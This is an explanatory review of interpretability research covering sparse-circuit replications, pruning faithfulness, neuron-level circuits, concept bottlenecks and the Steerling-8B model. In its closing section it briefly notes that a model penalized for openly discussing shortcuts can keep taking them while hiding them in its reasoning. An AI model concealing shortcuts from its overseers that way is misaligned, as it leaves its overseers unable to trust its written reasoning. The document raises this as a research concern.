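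In February 2026 Jacob Drori, who did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, published a replication using models trained on simple English stories. One of his three tasks was predicting "she" after "when Rita fell asleep,". On that task and one other, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, choosing between a period and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

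Drori counted nodes, which is a fairer comparison than counting edges because a sparse model has fewer edges between any given set of nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found that circuits in image models with 70% or 90% of their weights removed after training contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, than circuits in the dense model, but slightly more nodes. Those models were much less sparse than OpenAI's and weren't sparse from the start of training, so the result doesn't contradict Drori's, but it suggests that some of the sixteenfold difference may come from counting edges.

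Drori then checked whether the circuits matched the models they came from. He first changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Ordinary English has no such rule, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed fewer nodes, as one would hope, with about 10 giving a similar loss. But pruning can evidently create a behavior through the choice of what to remove.

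Some nodes also played different roles in the pruned circuits than in the full model. One node in a pruned circuit was negative on questions and close to zero elsewhere, but in the full model it didn't distinguish questions from statements. In another case, a head in the full model attended from the last token to the name. Pruning removed the parts that compute this attention pattern, so in the circuit the head attended equally to every token. It worked only because its remaining value nodes responded to little besides names.

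The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned on prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the pronoun to the first name, or by a shortcut, choosing the opposite of the second person's gender, which fails when both people have the same gender. On same-gender prompts the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

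The normalization step just before the logits partly explains this. Removing most nodes makes the activations smaller, so normalization amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the normalization scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in his larger model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the scale isn't enough.

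Drori points out that his results show flaws in the pruning algorithm but provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. He set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. He later thought that setting them to their average values, as OpenAI did, might have been more faithful, though it would take about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun. His criticism most weakens the sixteenfold figure in OpenAI's paper, which depends on pruning both models. It weakens the bracket circuit less, because that circuit predicted mistakes that the full model went on to make.

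A researcher who replied to Drori suggested removing random subsets of nodes, or subsets that an adversary picks to do the most damage, and accepting only circuits that keep working. This would help because pruning that always removes the same nodes together can select nodes whose effects cancel out in just the right way. The adversary needs limits, such as having to make one choice for a whole batch of prompts, or it could break faithful circuits by exploiting noise. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses both random and adversarial ablation to train a decomposition of a language model's weights.

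### Testing one weight at a time

Other evidence for sparse training doesn't involve pruning at all. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule can say when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and calculated

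$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_{\text{rule}}-L_0}{L_{\text{off}}-L_0}$$

where *L*₀ is the loss of the intact model, *L*_off the loss without the weight, and *L*_rule the loss with the weight restored by the rule. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and the rule brings the increase down to 0.0001, recovery is 90%. They also restored the weight only where the rule did *not* apply. A weight passes if recovery is at least 75% in the first case and at most 25% in the second. The rule may apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would recover everything and explain nothing.

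One weight in OpenAI's model matters only at the words "import" and "from", and the rule written for it recovers nearly all of its effect. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed when tested on text the rule-writing model had not been given. The stricter figure counts only weights that passed reliably across ten samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
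| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the best comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse model has about six times as many describable weights as the other. The test changes one weight and leaves the rest of the model running, so a search over combinations of nodes could not have produced this difference.

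Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model and 90% in Drori's fail the test. Even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter pass. The true share of understandable weights may be higher, because the rules refer only to nearby tokens and can't express something like "inside an open string". The rates also vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same. Even for the weights that pass, the rules describe only when each weight matters. A reader would still have to work out what each weight computes and how the parts of the model fit together.

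### Are ordinary models sparse enough?

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse models. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models, and the other is to find more efficient ways to train interpretable models. Other groups have since made progress on the first.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model to use as few attention connections between tokens as possible while keeping its loss below a set limit. The model kept 0.44% of the connections, and its loss rose only from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits in the finetuned models had up to 100 times fewer edges. But the nodes in these circuits are whole attention heads and feedforward layers, much coarser than the nodes in OpenAI's circuits,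 and the neurons inside those layers are no easier to interpret.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated each weight matrix of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, as the product of two sparse matrices, then adjusted the nonzero values. The result had a loss of 3.44. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45 and needed about 140 times as much training text. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits found in the sparsely trained model hardly hurt its answers, so it evidently didn't depend on them. This isn't a fair test of OpenAI's recipe, though, because about a third of the weights were nonzero and Yan and colleagues left out the limit on activations.

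The most direct challenge comes from work on unmodified models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies underrated neurons as units for describing circuits because they used the output of a feedforward layer, which mixes all its neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence, which treats the model as linear around a given input, closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

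They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model from Meta, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form when the other neurons were fixed at their average values. Removing those 200 eliminated nearly all of the preference.

In a second experiment, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

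The researcher who replied to Drori suspects that recent work on neurons benefits from the same lucky cancellations as pruned circuits, but hasn't checked. The risk is probably smaller here, because Arora and colleagues rank neurons one at a time instead of searching for the combination with the lowest loss. The Dallas experiment also changed neurons in the full model, with nothing else removed.

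These results weaken the case for sparse training considerably. Someone who wants to find the neurons behind an answer, or change the answer, can apparently do so in an ordinary model without any extra training compute. Understanding how the neurons work together is harder. Arora and colleagues say that their circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce just over 80% of the verb preference, while the quote circuit has nine connections. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the OpenAI researchers predicted the bracket errors by following a handful of connections. Using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute makes sense mainly for people who need to understand how neurons work together, and so far they can do that only for very simple tasks in small models.

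## Steerling-8B and the concept bottleneck, 2020 to 2026

Researchers who study sparse transformers have to work out what each neuron means after training. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose and name the concepts beforehand. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a classifier into two stages. The first, *g*, turns an input *x* into scores for named concepts, and the second, *f*, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

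$$\hat y=f(g(x))$$

In one example, the input is an X-ray, the concepts include "bone spurs", and the answer is how severe the patient's arthritis is. A doctor who sees that the model missed a bone spur can correct that concept's score and get a new prediction. The error rates were comparable to those of standard models, but training required labels for every concept as well as for the answer.

A concept's score can also carry information unrelated to the concept, which is called leakage. Suppose the score for "bone spurs" is 0.90 for younger patients with spurs and 0.95 for older ones. The model identifies the spurs correctly in both groups, but the second stage can use the difference to infer the patient's age. Leakage is most likely when the two stages are trained together, because training then rewards any score that helps the second stage. Training the second stage on the true labels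 removes that reward, since the label is 1 for both younger and older patients with spurs. But the second stage then doesn't learn to handle the first stage's mistakes.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input, and questioned joint training in particular. This evidence came from post hoc tools and has their usual weaknesses.

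### How Steerling-8B works

The company Guide Labs applied the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, which it announced in *Steerling-8B* (2026) and offers through its own product. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) is the model's technical report.

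No existing list of concepts was broad enough for general text, so Guide Labs had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and the language model named the groups. After merging near-duplicates, the team had 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labeled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

People can understand many of these concepts. Nine annotators looked at lists of words associated with 100 of them, and 55% of their responses rated the list as a recognizable concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for human-written names. The labels on individual passages are less reliable. A language model judging them on new text gave an average score of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is "moderately present".

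Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore tokens in a text that have been replaced with masks. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, beginning wherever it is most confident. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the mask gives the model a learned representation of missing information, which they use as a baseline to estimate how much each input token mattered.

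The readable part comes just before the logits. Steerling writes the transformer's last list of activations, its final hidden state *h*, as a sum of three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j$$

The first part, $\hat k$, comes from the known concepts, the ones with labels. Each has an activation *k_i* between 0 and 1 and a fixed vector *K_i*. The second part, $\hat u$, comes from 101,196 unknown concepts that the model discovers for itself. The residual *ε* is whatever remains. In its final form the model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token. As in a Backpack, the last step is linear, so the logit of a token *y* with output vector *W_y* is also a sum:

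$$\text{logit}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat k+W_y\cdot\hat u+W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

Suppose a logit of 2.5 is the sum of 3.0 from known concepts, −1.0 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Madsen and colleagues measure "concept contribution" as the share of the total magnitude that comes from known and unknown concepts together, which here is 4.0/4.5, or 0.89. The known concepts supply only 3.0/4.5, or 0.67. If the known concepts had contributed 0.1 and the unknown ones 3.9, the measure would still be 0.89, even though the named concepts would explain almost nothing.

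The exact sum is, by itself, weak evidence that the concepts matter. In an unedited run, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the model would give the same output without the module. If the concept part produced nonsense and contributed 10 to the logit, the residual would contribute −7.5 and the logit would still be 2.5. The concepts become useful only if training makes them account for most of the hidden state and match their names.

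Training therefore has three goals besides predicting tokens. The known concepts should match the labels, the unknown concepts should reproduce what the known ones leave out, and the two groups should not be correlated. Training also randomly drops some of the residual, so the model can't fully rely on it. Since each label covers a whole passage, a known concept can match its label by being active at just one or a few of the passage's tokens. If a concept's activation is 0.5 at one token, 0.4 at another and zero elsewhere, the model's probability that the concept is present is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7.

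To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's concept activations with the true labels, always at the start of pretraining and half the time later. In mid-training, a shorter second phase of 150 billion tokens, they gradually reduced the replacement to zero to prepare the model for real use, when no labels are available. This also brought back the conditions in which leakage can develop.

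### What the concept module costs

The module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the researchers expect it to make up less than 1% in frontier models. This overhead is very small compared with the 100 to 1,000 times more compute that weight-sparse transformers need. Whether the module makes the rest of the model worse matters more than the overhead.

Madsen and colleagues trained families of smaller next-token transformers and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For several compute budgets *C*, they estimated the lowest loss any model size could reach, then fitted the power law $L=aC^{-b}$. Adding the module raised the exponent *b* from 0.060 to 0.070 for next-token models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for diffusion models. They describe the module's effect as a "small, fixed" offset and conclude that the performance lost to interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

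However, a change in the exponent means that the percentage gap in loss varies with compute. If the module raised the loss by a constant percentage, *a* would change and *b* would stay the same. If a next-token model with the module had a 5% higher loss than one without it at 10¹⁹ operations, the fitted exponents would imply a gap of 2.6% at 10²⁰, and the model with the module would have the lower loss a little above 10²¹. It is hard to see why the module would make a model better at predicting text. A more plausible explanation, from Madsen and colleagues, is that the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which handicaps them severely and makes the larger ones seem to improve unusually fast.

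This explanation makes the exponents poor evidence about large models. The researchers trained models both with and without the module only at budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations, while Steerling used 7.6 × 10²². Extending the power law that far predicted a loss of 2.25, but Steerling's was 2.72. A more flexible fit, which includes a floor on the loss, came closer at 2.61.

The second kind of fit allows a rough comparison at equal compute. It puts the loss floor for diffusion models without the module at 2.66. At that value, an ordinary diffusion model with Steerling's compute could beat it by at most 0.06, ignoring differences in training data. But the 90% confidence interval for the floor runs from 1.95 to 2.84, so the gap could be as large as 0.77. With a gap that large, the ordinary model would give the correct token more than twice the probability Steerling does on a typical prediction.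 The fits are consistent with the module barely raising the loss, but they don't rule out a large increase. Comparing Steerling with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would give a much better answer.

Instead, Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The table includes scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

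| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of 7 tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The other models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% behind, close to the "within approximately 10%" that Madsen and colleagues claim. It beats two of them, but comes last if GSM8K is excluded. Its score on that test rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after mid-training on text with much more math. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Steerling then averages 33.6 on a different set of six tests, while five other models average 45.4.

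These gaps don't measure the module's effect on performance either, because Steerling was trained with less compute and on different data. Its developers also masked too much of the text in pretraining, which lowered its MMLU score until mid-training corrected the problem. A model with this module can score about as well as some ordinary models of its size, but clearly worse than others.

The clearest evidence that interpretability lowers performance comes from removing the residual. In an earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a stricter design with no residual, in which every prediction had to go through the concepts. They reported that it performed almost as well as ordinary models and called interpretability a "fixed tax". Madsen and colleagues later tried removing the residual from a model with about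 1.5 billion parameters, but kept it in the end. Without it, the model's loss was much higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, leveled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

The two results are hard to reconcile. They may differ because the later design compresses the vectors of the unknown concepts to save parameters. In another test, this compression made the model rely more on its residual, so removing the residual may do more damage in this design. Whatever the explanation, the small performance loss reported for Steerling applies to a design in which some of the prediction bypasses the concepts.

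### How much the concepts explain

Steerling's concept contribution was 0.876 after mid-training, so about an eighth of the total magnitude came from the residual. That figure covers both known and unknown concepts. For the known ones, the researchers checked whether each concept's name matches the tokens its vector promotes. A language model rated the match at 3.77 out of 5 on average, between a partial match and a good one with minor noise.

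The separation between known and unknown concepts was less stable. The measure of correlation between them stayed near zero for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to the heavy masking and to labels replacing the model's own activations less and less often. The measure was 1.91 at the end of pretraining, 1.55 after mid-training and 2.86 after instruction tuning. If unknown concepts duplicate a known one such as "gender", suppressing the known concept may leave an unlabeled copy in place.

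The company also argues that this kind of interpretability improves with scale. In the small runs, larger models detected concepts better and separated the two groups more cleanly, while more training text brought the concepts closer to their names. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that Steerling separated the groups better than the small models had predicted, but this is true for only one of two fits. Steerling scored 1.55 on the correlation measure, where lower is better, and a fit based on total compute had predicted 2.16. Guide Labs prefers a second fit, which treats model size and data separately, because it explains the small runs better. That fit predicted 0.62, so Steerling did worse than it predicted.

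### Steering against prompting

If the concepts work as intended, a user should be able to change what the model writes by turning one up. Guide Labs does this by adding the concept's vector to the activations in the transformer's layers, starting partway through the network. Turning a concept down is harder because subtracting its vector also raises the logits of tokens whose vectors point the other way. For a concept about publishing, this promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers therefore lower only the logits that the concept would have raised.

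They tested amplification on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2, once for how strongly it expressed the concept and once for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low. For prompting, they put the concept's name and description before the prompt.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
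|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model produced more of the target concept than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The researchers concluded that the model couldn't respond well to added vectors because it had never encountered them in training. During mid-training, they therefore added concept vectors at selected tokens and trained the model to activate those concepts and predict related words.

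This helped, but steering still scored slightly below prompting on the model before mid-training, the only version on which Madsen and colleagues scored prompting. Prompting might have improved too, since mid-training improved the model on every benchmark they tracked. The test therefore doesn't show that built-in concepts control a model better than plain instructions. Steering could still be useful when a developer wants an adjustable setting or wants to change behavior without adding text to the prompt.

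*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B alongside an ordinary model and concluded that mechanistic methods can't correct language model errors. The study wrongly describes all 33,732 of Steerling's concepts as medical, so its results for Steerling need rechecking.

### Opaque layers and training on the explanation

Steerling's 32 transformer layers, which compute the hidden state, are as opaque as those of any other model. If Steerling adds 27 and 15 incorrectly, a concept such as "arithmetic" might contribute about as much to the wrong answer as it would have to the right one, so a reader wouldn't learn where the calculation failed. Backpacks have the same limitation, since their readable senses depend on weights from an ordinary transformer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and promise only that specified questions about the output have reliable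 answers, not that people can understand every neuron or attention head. One of those questions is which training passages resemble an output, and they note that resemblance doesn't show that a passage caused it. The Prototype Transformer, published in February 2026, applies interpretability by design inside the layers by replacing attention.

Another objection, from a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, is that training a model to produce the right concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Once developers train on an explanation, it is no longer an independent check, because the model can learn to give the expected explanation without changing how it reaches its answers.

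Guide Labs can reply that its concepts are part of the sum that produces the logits. If a concept contributes 3.0 to a logit, setting that contribution to zero while holding the other parts fixed lowers the logit by exactly 3.0. Randomly dropping the residual also encourages the model to put useful information in the concepts. This is a good answer to the objection that the concepts are causally irrelevant, but it depends on holding the residual fixed, since a recalculated residual would cancel the edit.

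It doesn't solve leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. The model would report the concept's effect on the logit correctly, but the label wouldn't mention that gender contributed to it. A bank or employer that checked only the labels could miss discrimination. Written reasoning has a similar problem. A model penalized in training for openly discussing shortcuts can learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

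Guide Labs' published measures cover whether concepts match their labels, how much of the logit the concepts supply, whether they overlap with the unknown concepts, and which words they promote. None of these measures tests for leakage directly. A more direct test would be to take many passages about sports with the same concept labels and check whether the exact activation of "sports" predicts the gender of the people in them.
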